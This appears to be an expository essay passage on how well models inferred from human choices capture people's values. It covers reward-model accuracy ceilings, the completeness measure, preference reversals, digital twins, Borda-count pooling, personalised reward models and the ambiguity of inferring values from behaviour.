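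In 2022 and 2023, reward models commonly matched 60–75% of human labels. More recent figures vary widely with the kind of judgement. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. A proprietary model picked the winner 74.2% of the time on general questions and 87.5% on mathematics, while a public model scored 59.6% and 70.8%. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests AI judges of agents' work on computer tasks, the best judge reached 89.7%. The ceiling is probably much higher for such a judge than for a model of taste, because there is usually a fact about whether an agent did its job.

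Benchmark designers can also raise the ceiling by how they collect and select data. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gave its raters a detailed rubric for judging legal answers and reports agreement of around 80%. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the raters could not agree on them. DualEval's accuracy figures leave out ties, and the study of personalised answers dropped the "slightly better" pairs. These are reasonable ways to get cleaner labels, but they make accuracies hard to compare across benchmarks. If a modeller dropped tea and coffee from the lunch example, the ceiling would rise from 71.7% to 80%, and so would the accuracy of all three models in the table, without any change to the models.

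### Completeness

Since the best achievable score differs so much between problems, it makes sense to judge a model against that score instead of against perfection. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, call their version of this "completeness", the share of the predictable variation in the data that a model captures. An earlier version of the article, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), defines it as

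completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

where the naive error comes from a simple rule such as guessing at random. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers use a lookup table. For each situation, the table contains the best single prediction from the training data, such as the average answer or the most common choice. With enough observations of each situation, no rule that uses the same information can do much better.

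One example uses 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who said what sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule, which predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout, had a squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities, had an error of 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58, so prospect theory achieved 36.43 of the 38.23 points of possible improvement, making it 95% complete. Expected utility theory, which uses undistorted probabilities, was only 11% complete.

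The measure can also change how two results compare. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was about two-thirds complete in two sets of games, although it predicted the wrong move 49% of the time in the first set and 44% of the time in the second. The lowest achievable error was also lower in the second set, at 34% compared with 41% in the first.

In another test, people made up sequences of eight coin flips, and the models predicted the last flip from the other seven. The best model reduced the error from 0.25 to only 0.2492. No model could have reduced it to zero, but the lookup table reduced it to 0.2441, so the best model captured about 14% of the predictable pattern.

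Like the accuracy ceiling, completeness depends on what the modeller knows. When the researchers sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries, the lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The method also needs many observations of each situation. This is feasible with 50 lotteries, but a modeller could hardly build such a table for chatbot answers when most pairs are new and only a few people judge each one.

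Completeness also depends on the error measure. In the lunch example, the model that gave 0.51 every time is 100% complete by accuracy, because no model could predict more of the woman's choices correctly, but only about 6% complete by log loss. The log loss figure is more useful to anyone who wants to know how strong her preferences are.

A high score may also come from flexibility, since a theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit many patterns of behaviour, including ones that nobody exhibits. Fudenberg and colleagues said in 2019 that they couldn't tell whether this explained prospect theory's 95%. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) returned to the Zurich lotteries but, instead of fitting the theories to the answers, drew each theory's parameters at random from values that earlier research had made plausible. For lotteries over gains, prospect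 theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, so most of its success doesn't seem to come from flexibility. Expected utility theory kept 85%. A theory based on people's aversion to disappointment kept only 3%, so nearly all of its success had come from fitting.

### Preference reversals

Researchers can also measure how strongly people prefer an option by asking them to put a price on it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one option but put a higher price on the other. If people had stable values, they should usually put the higher price on the option they choose.

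Their design uses two bets. One offers a high chance of a moderate prize, such as an 80% chance of $10, and the other is a long shot at a bigger prize, such as a 20% chance of $45. Participants choose between the bets and also price each bet separately by stating the sure amount they would consider equally good. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, is much rarer.

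Random error would produce some reversals, but if it affected choices and prices equally, both kinds of reversal should be about equally common. Many psychologists therefore concluded that people have no stable preferences between such bets and construct preferences when asked. Others thought that the preferences exist but one of the two methods gives a biased measure of them. Either way, a preference model fitted to choices would rank the bets differently from one fitted to prices, even if each predicted its own kind of held-out data well.

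O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, question whether lopsided reversals show that preferences are unstable. In their model, each person has one true value for a gamble. Her choices and stated prices both reflect that value plus random noise, which averages zero but can differ in size between the two tasks.

Suppose a gamble is worth $12 to someone, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $2 when she states a price. If she is offered a certain $10 instead, she will take it 31% of the time, but she will price the gamble below $10 only 16% of the time. She looks more cautious when choosing, although her preference is the same in both tasks. If the certain amount is $14, she looks less cautious when choosing, because she takes the money 69% of the time but prices the gamble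 below $14 84% of the time.

So stable preferences don't imply equal percentages, and what they do imply depends on the other assumptions. If the noise only has to average zero, any pair of percentages is possible, so no result could count against stable preferences. If the noise is also symmetric, meaning errors in either direction are equally likely, each person's two percentages must fall on the same side of 50%. The same holds for a whole group if people's true values are spread symmetrically around their average and the noise is unrelated to those values. If we assume only that the noise is symmetric, the group's percentages can differ by up to 50 points.

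O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. In 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing, as the classic finding would suggest. The table gives the share of experiments in which each test rejected stable preferences:

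| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Identical noise in choices and valuations | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences, and symmetric preferences | 20% | 12% |
| Symmetric noise unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Symmetric noise only | 3% | 0% |

Most of the apparent evidence against stable preferences therefore depended on assuming identical noise, and there was never much support for that assumption. But passing one of the three new, weaker tests is not much evidence that preferences are stable, because a group in which 90% chose the safer option and only 51% valued it more highly would pass even the strictest of them.

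The recent experiments allow a stricter test because they link each person's choices to her own valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided the experiments into 84 groups, each built around one valuation task, and assumed both preferences and noise were normally distributed. They estimated the average preference in each group twice, once from choices and once from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the statistical method.

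Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the rest. Choices seemed more cautious than valuations when people chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes, but less cautious when the gamble had three. There was no clear pattern when both options were gambles with two outcomes. These results don't fit the old conclusion that choosing makes people more cautious than pricing.

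The rejections might still be partly due to the assumption of normal distributions. The valuations were lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean, so the assumption is at best an approximation. Preferences that differ between tasks would also explain the results, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can fully separate the two explanations.

They also estimate that the standard deviation of choices was about twice that of valuations. If preferences are stable, choices are a much noisier measure. A modeller who inferred the strength of the average preference from the consistency of the answers would estimate it to be about half as strong using choices as using valuations. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both from the same people, which at least makes such a discrepancy visible.

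## Accurate on average, wrong about the person

A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right about most people. For example, the rule that every commuter drives alone was right for most of the workers in the BART survey, although it contains no information about how commuters differ. More elaborate models can get most of their accuracy this way, even when they have a lot of data about each person.

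### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that is given a long record about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues tested such twins on a panel of US adults in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in Science Advances in 2026). Each member had already spent more than two hours answering over 500 questions. More than half were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive abilities, economic preferences, common biases and reactions to prices. To create a twin, the researchers put a person's entire record, about 128,000 characters, into GPT-4.1's prompt.

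They then invited the panel back for 19 new sub-studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and political news. In all, 1,784 people took part in at least one, and each person's twin answered the same questions. The researchers had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. This differs from the share of answers the twin got right. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the gap is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which is high when people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

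| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the twin was off by about 1.5 points on average. With no personal data, the model was off by about 1.6. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using the demographic facts was not statistically significant.

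A model can reach a respectable-sounding accuracy of about 0.75 without any information about the people whose answers it predicts. If people's answers were spread evenly along a slider, a model that always chose the midpoint would score exactly 0.75. Its correlation with their answers would be undefined because its predictions would never vary.

Correlation can also improve while accuracy barely changes. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, missing by one point each time. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show which person felt less in control. Something like this happened in one sub-study, where the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from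 0.892 to 0.907.

Which measure matters more depends on the use. A company deciding which customers to offer a product to first must rank them, so correlation is more relevant. Someone who wants a twin to negotiate on her behalf needs it to get her own answers right. The twins were weak by both standards, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

The twins' answers were also too alike, varying less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full-record twin was closer to the model with no personal data (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to its own human (0.252), and closest to the twin with only demographic facts (0.132). This is partly to be expected, because a model with little useful information about someone can usually reduce its error by staying near the average. So a test that rewards small errors will tend to favour models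 that make people look more similar than they are.

Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, people with lower incomes, and people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. Predictions that stay near the average would produce some of this pattern, because they are least accurate for people far from the average.

The language model may not be the only reason the predictions were weak. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same records, together with up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Five hundred answers about personality and economic preferences may reveal little about whether someone will share an article.

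### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked fixed questions, ranging from their life stories to their views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. A language model then read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

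The original version of the paper became known for a figure of 85%. This was the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. A revised version from 2026, which uses a newer language model, gives the figures separately. Here accuracy does mean the share of answers that match exactly:

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Divided by participants' own consistency |
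|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone therefore scores 75% on the measure that produced the 85% figure. The interviews added about 10 percentage points to that baseline, which is substantial and far more than the Columbia twins added.

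The original paper also reported a much higher correlation than the Columbia study, but it calculated this across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. Some survey statements get stronger agreement than others from most Americans. If a model predicted the typical answer to each question for everyone, its predictions would therefore correlate well with almost anyone's answers, without distinguishing one person from another.

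The difference in measures doesn't explain everything. Park and colleagues' simulations with interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal data 64% of the time. The Columbia twins were closer to the generic model than to the real people. Park and colleagues used a newer language model, but their task was probably easier too. People's answers to some questions about politics and religion are a good guide to their answers to others, while many of the Columbia sub-studies asked about unfamiliar situations.

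The advantage also disappeared in five economic games played for real money, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Of the outcomes tested, these choices were the closest to what a preference model is supposed to predict. Simulations given the two-hour interview and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29 of the scale, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by only 0.21.

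Park and colleagues also found smaller gaps between groups. The gaps by education and income were no larger than the differences in how consistently people in those groups repeated their own answers. Predictions for less educated people may therefore be poorer partly because their accuracy ceiling is lower. Three of the paper's authors co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a starker contrast between groups and individuals. The researchers asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots and rank them, then gave a language model each participant's profile and had it do the same. The chatbots' overall popularity among simulated users had a correlation of 0.98 with their popularity among real ones. Yet the simulated user picked the same favourite as the real person only 32.3% of the time, when chance would give 25%.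 Letting the model read the participant's actual conversations raised this to only 40.1%. For comparison, the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A correlation across four chatbots is a weak test, but a developer might report such a result to show that simulated users work.

### When people want different things

Developers usually fit a single reward model to comparisons from many people. The model then gives each answer one score, whoever is asking.

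Suppose 60 out of 100 users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of value, and the other 40 prefer B by 5 units. If they all always choose the answer they prefer, the most accurate single prediction is A, which is right 60% of the time. But giving everyone B would produce 140 more units of value than giving everyone A, because the second group would gain 200 units and the first would lose 60. More comparisons of the same kind would never show this, because they don't record how strongly each user prefers an answer.

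The comparisons would reveal more if users chose inconsistently. If these users followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group would choose A only 73% of the time, because a gap of 1 is small, while the second group would almost always choose B. B would then win about 56% of all comparisons. But if the same users chose more consistently, as if the gaps were 3 and 15, A would win 57%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when each person contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee the highest average value, however many people take part.

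The example assumes that one person's unit of value is worth the same as another's. The standard objection is that choices can't establish this. A person who always picks the better option would make the same choices if all her values were multiplied by ten. Noisy choices don't help, because a decisive person will seem to care more than a hesitant one, just as the woman ordering lunch seemed to care less when she was in a hurry. Gölz and colleagues need a common scale for their results, so they assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

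This is a good objection to inferring total value from comparison data, but a less persuasive reason to give up on comparing people altogether. Most passengers on a full bus can tell that a man on crutches needs a seat more than they do, and they don't learn this from his choices. A developer also doesn't avoid the problem by choosing A because more people prefer it. If she then claims that A is better for the users as a group, she has in effect counted a mild preference and an urgent one equally.

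### How pooling becomes a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the reward model learns to give the Pell Grant information a low score. The majority benefits slightly, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

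Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the model doesn't receive. They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to data with hidden context ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited data, an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

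Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any option's score can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each option A,

sum over B of 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))) = sum over B of p(A over B)

where p is the share of people who actually choose A over B. The left side is the number of comparisons the model expects A to win, one against each rival, and the right side is the number it really wins on average. Since the left side rises with A's score, the option with more wins must have the higher score. Zermelo had already found this equation for his chess model, but he assumed that the formula was true of the players. The ranking result holds even when the formula is false.

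With only two options, the Borda count is a simple majority vote. A third option can change the winner. Suppose C is a clumsier version of B. The 60 users who like A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest. It predicts that B will beat A about 58% of the time, when B wins only 40%.

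This model has a predictive accuracy of 66.7% over the three pairs, whereas a model that ranked A first and B second would reach 73.3%. Standard fitting misses the more accurate ranking because it maximises the probability of the data, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three win rates. B also has the greater total value in the earlier example, but this is a coincidence, since the reward model would rank B first even if B's supporters barely cared.

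Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates like C to be common in chatbot data, since language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. They also note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It is also vulnerable to strategic voting. If A's 60 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

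The Borda count loses most of the information about how strongly people prefer an option because it uses only the option's position in each person's ranking. An answer that decides whether a student can afford college counts no more than one that another student slightly prefers to the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if people choose without noise and the model can't tell who chose what, no method can always recover even the order of the options' average values. Pooling people's choices does recover that order in some cases, such as when individuals differ from the average at random and in the same pattern for every option. The Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because it matters enormously to a few students and hardly at all to the rest.

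### Learning a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by learning a distribution of values for each option instead of a single score. In one version, the model estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the answers' means divided by their combined spread. If people choose an answer over some alternatives less reliably than its mean would suggest, it gets a wide distribution. Developers can take this as a sign that something missing from the model's input is affecting people's choices.

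They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters who judged which answer was more helpful and half from raters who judged which was less harmful. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two criteria, even though the models did not receive the raters' instructions.

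The researchers also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that learned a distribution of scores for each answer did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers by their mean scores, but only 13.4% when it ranked them by a very pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66.2% with both rankings, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the large difference in how they treated harmful answers.

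A distribution doesn't recover the missing preference strengths. If people compared only A and B and split 60–40 in A's favor, the best-fitting model would still give A the higher mean, by about a quarter of the combined standard deviation. The data would contain no sign that B's supporters cared five times as much. Ranking by pessimistic estimates also gives great weight to whoever objects most strongly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

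### Personalised reward models

If developers know who made each comparison, they can try to model each person separately. The main obstacle is a lack of data. PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, contains only about 20 usable comparisons for a typical user. In *EXACT* (2026), separate reward models for ten PRISM users had an average accuracy between 50% and 59%, depending on the underlying language model. Guessing would give 50%.

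Most newer methods therefore use other people's data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a reward model on some users so that it can adapt to new ones from a few examples. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a written persona to guide the model's judgements.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests such models on 2,830 questions from real users. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's particular needs and another that deliberately ignored them. The best score in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, from a model that had seen no information about the user. Five personalised methods scored between 49% and 68%.

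The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalised methods, because some of them normally learn from several questions per user and the benchmark has only one. But the top score is also a problem for the benchmark, because it shows that a model can evidently get three quarters of these "personal" preferences right by recognising generally good answers. Ma and colleagues suggest that users' particular needs partly overlap with what people want in general. Their human raters also rated the rejected answers slightly lower for general helpfulness, at about 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. A useful check would be to give a personalised model another user's profile and see how far its score falls.

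Kirk and colleagues tested this more directly, because their participants had all rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. They compared four chatbots. One was trained on the pooled PRISM ratings. A second, personalised chatbot was trained on the same ratings and also learned a small set of numbers representing each user. The other two were the original chatbot and a version that received a description of the user in its prompt. Participants didn't know which was which. When they saw one response from each, they chose the personalised chatbot 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the one with the description 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised chatbot only 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one.

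Most of the benefit came from the pooled data. This may be because people want much the same things from a chatbot, or because 20 comparisons are too few to show how they differ. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled chatbot may already have been partly personalised, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. On this evidence, pooling seems to harm the average user less than the example with A and B might suggest. But the average gain would also be small if personalisation did nothing for most users and a great deal for a few, such as the students who need to hear about the grant.

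## Different values that predict the same choices

Even with a separate reward model for every user and unlimited data about each one, a developer could still get users' values wrong, because the values inferred from choices depend on the rule the developer assumes links values to choices.

Identification fails when several sets of values, each paired with its own choice rule, fit the choices equally well, so that no amount of data would single one out. In cases of misspecification, one set of values does fit best, but it is the wrong one because the model cannot represent the person's real choice rule.

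### Pursuing a goal or bungling its opposite

Suppose a woman takes the fastest route to work every morning. The obvious explanation is that she wants to arrive early and knows which route is fastest. Another is that she wants to arrive late but always mistakes the fastest route for the slowest. If roadworks change which route is fastest, both explanations predict that she will switch to the new fastest route.

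Different values can also predict the same choices in the Bradley–Terry formula if we multiply the difference in value by a number β, which represents how closely choices follow values. If β is 1, the formula is unchanged, and values of 2 for A and 1 for B give a 0.73 probability of choosing A. If β is −1 and the values are −2 and −1, the probability is still 0.73. Reversing the signs of β and all the values leaves the probability for every pair of options unchanged, so the two models have the same accuracy and the same log loss.

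Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes, a "planner". For any behaviour and any values, some planner leads from those values to that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one can always pick a planner that ignores the values and produces the behaviour. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so predictive accuracy is perfect from the start and watching her for longer adds no information.

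This ambiguity about values can lead to harmful decisions, unlike a constant added to all the values, which is harmless. Some other kinds of ambiguity disappear if the modeller can watch a fully rational person in enough different environments, but this one remains. Regret is the value lost by acting on the learned model instead of the true values. Suppose an assistant must pick A or B for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If the assistant always picks A, its regret could be as high as 2. Flipping a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other method has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a similar theorem to behaviour in general. Whatever an assistant does, some set of values that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the maximum possible.

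### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, but this gives little reason to reject the seemingly contrived explanation that the woman wants to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The program for the contrived explanation is hardly longer than the program for the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner.

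Other absurd explanations may be shorter than the sensible one. Perhaps the woman values nothing and simply behaves as she does, or perhaps she values, at each moment, exactly what she is doing, and so never makes a mistake. Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code. A goal such as "get to work early" can shorten that description by summing up hundreds of mornings, even in an absurd explanation. A program can compute her behaviour from the sensible explanation, then discard the goal and keep the behaviour. So the absurd explanations are never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

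The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how big they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible explanation of a shopper's choices would have to specify the size of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

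This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour in different ways, so the sensible explanation must contain something beyond the behaviour. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But the case against relying on simplicity doesn't need the conjecture, because simplicity can't establish what the woman wants if it can't rule out the explanation with the signs reversed.

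People can still work out what others value. They judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, called normative assumptions. One might be that a man who groans as the train doors close wanted to catch the train. Another is that β is positive, which is built into the standard Bradley–Terry model. Assuming a positive β rules out the explanation that the woman wants to be late, but a modeller still can't tell from it which of a person's choices are mistakes.

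### Ninety-nine dull days

Accuracy can also mislead a modeller who considers only sensible explanations. In 2017, the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described someone who does a boring task every day for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that represented her plan perfectly would be right every time, but even a few small errors would make it no more accurate than the first.

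Suppose a student studies every day for 99 days and takes an exam on day 100. One model assumes that she studies for pleasure and predicts that she will study on all 100 days. Another correctly assumes that she studies in order to pass, but wrongly predicts that she will take three days off when friends visit. The first model is 99% accurate despite having the wrong values, while the second is 97% accurate. Log loss might also favor the first model. If the first model gives studying a probability of 0.99 every day, its log loss is 0.056. If the second gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever she actually does each day, including taking the exam, its log loss is 0.105.

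The mistake would become obvious if, on day 40, her college offered her the qualification without the exam. The first model predicts that she would keep studying, and the second predicts that she would stop.

The data may not even include day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an online service might have a record of a student reading course notes on most days, but not of the exam or the internship it helped her get. On that record, the model that assumes she studies for pleasure would predict her choices correctly every time. Many datasets consist of short snapshots of many different people, which are even less useful for telling such models apart because they don't cover anyone's plan from beginning to end.

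A real student's behavior would give more evidence of her goal. Someone who wants to pass an exam concentrates on the topics likely to come up, so a model that correctly represented her goal should better predict the details of what she reads. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable reply, but they warn that similar hopes have failed before. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet language models with such trees built in predicted the next word less accurately than models that treated a text as a plain sequence of words. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the trees helped mainly with uncommon sentences, which have little effect on an average score. Similarly, a person's long-term goals might visibly affect her behavior on only a few days. One remedy they suggest is to identify the predictions most closely tied to her goals and concentrate on getting those right.

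### Alice's deadline

In another of their examples, Alice has nine days for a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. She loses 1 unit of value by working and gains a benefit by finishing the paper, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The modeller has to estimate the benefit. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on day 1 if the benefit exceeded the loss, and otherwise would never write it. Alice writes it on day 9.

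Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. The first makes the standard assumption that she chooses optimally, apart from some random noise. After she has waited six days, this model assigns a very high probability to the benefit being smaller than the cost, which would mean that she doesn't much care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the model can explain her behaviour only as very noisy, and its estimate of the benefit returns to roughly where it began. The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives far more weight to today than to tomorrow but hardly distinguishes between day 30 and day 31. This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

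Someone can care about a task and still leave it until the last day. Suppose writing a paper has a utility of −1 for Alice on the day she writes it and 4 two days later, and she divides each utility by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, writing it today is worth −1 + 4/3, or 0.33. Writing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4, or 0.50, and writing it the day after is worth 0.47. She therefore plans to write it tomorrow, but the next day she does the same calculation and puts it off again. On day 9, the last day, her only alternative is not to write it at all, which is worth 0, so she writes it.

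The standard model's error hardly affects its accuracy. Once its estimate of the benefit is low, it predicts that Alice will wait, and it is right every day until the last. But a friend who relied on that estimate might advise her to drop the paper when she needs help getting started.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is rational apart from noise can greatly worsen estimates of her values. This happened in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task with a short-sighted planner. But allowing for the right type of irrationality often produced much better estimates, even if the model had its degree wrong. So a modeller may not need to know exactly how steeply Alice discounts the future, as long as the model allows for discounting.

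### Bob's cigarettes

Alice's behaviour on day 9 is at least a clue that she cares about the paper. Bob, another of Steinhardt and Evans's characters, is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or he may be convinced that he would start again anyway. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he doesn't value it but smokes because he is addicted both predict his behaviour accurately across a wide range of real and hypothetical situations.

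Steinhardt and Evans would expect an AI assistant that respected Bob's values not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They deny that this would be paternalistic, since the assistant would not be imposing anyone else's values on him. They conclude that predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value. Bob's case is meant to show that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because a friend could know that Alice wants to write her paper without being able to predict which day she will write it.

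One could argue that Bob does prefer smoking, since he keeps choosing it, and that his wish to be a non-smoker is only a belief about himself. Gul and Pesendorfer would presumably say that whether he ought to prefer something else is a question for his therapist. More data about Bob's smoking can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same data. They disagree about whether a person's values are whatever moves him to act or what he would endorse on reflection. Knowing whether Bob has ever tried to quit helps only if one already assumes that his attempts to quit reflect his values better than his relapses do, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

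### Testing in other situations

Steinhardt has proposed a more demanding test for models that may be misspecified. They should predict well in a wide variety of situations, including ones where someone has intervened to change the circumstances. Suppose a kiosk records the drinks it sells but not the temperature. A model fitted to its July sales might give lemonade a high value that mostly reflects the weather. The model would predict held-out sales from July well but January sales badly.

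This test would expose several of the errors above. The student who wanted only to pass would stop studying if she got her qualification early. If Alice had to write her paper today or never, the model that assumes she doesn't care would predict that she wouldn't write it, but she would. However, modellers seldom have data from the situations they most want to test, and Steinhardt acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a model to do well in situations nobody has observed.

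Bob's case is difficult for a different reason. This kind of test needs a situation where the rival theories predict different behaviour, and Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob so that such situations are hard to find. Under both theories, he would turn down even a perfect treatment. A real smoker might accept it, and then the test would be informative. For the commuter who wants to be late, no situation could separate the two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every case.

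### Which errors are harmless

Nobody knows exactly how people turn values into choices, so a modeller needs to know how wrong the assumed choice rule can be before the inferred values become misleading. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines this question for methods that infer a person's values from sequences of actions. Researchers who use these methods only to imitate an expert don't need the inferred values to be right, as long as the imitation is good, but Skalse and Abate focused mainly on using them to find out what people want. They assumed unlimited data, so all the errors they studied come from the model's assumptions.

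If the modeller only needs values that recommend the same best policy as the person's true values, Boltzmann rationality tolerates the widest range of behaviour of any standard choice rule. This rule extends the Bradley–Terry formula to sequences of actions. It works as long as the person's most frequent action in every situation is also the best one for her. Her other choices can follow almost any pattern.

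Suppose a diner likes soup best, then salad, then pasta. The menu has a large photograph of the pasta, so she orders soup 50% of the time, pasta 30% and salad 20%. A modeller who fits the usual formula will correctly put soup first but will rank pasta above salad. This error does no harm while soup is available, but if the soup runs out, the model will favour pasta even though she prefers salad.

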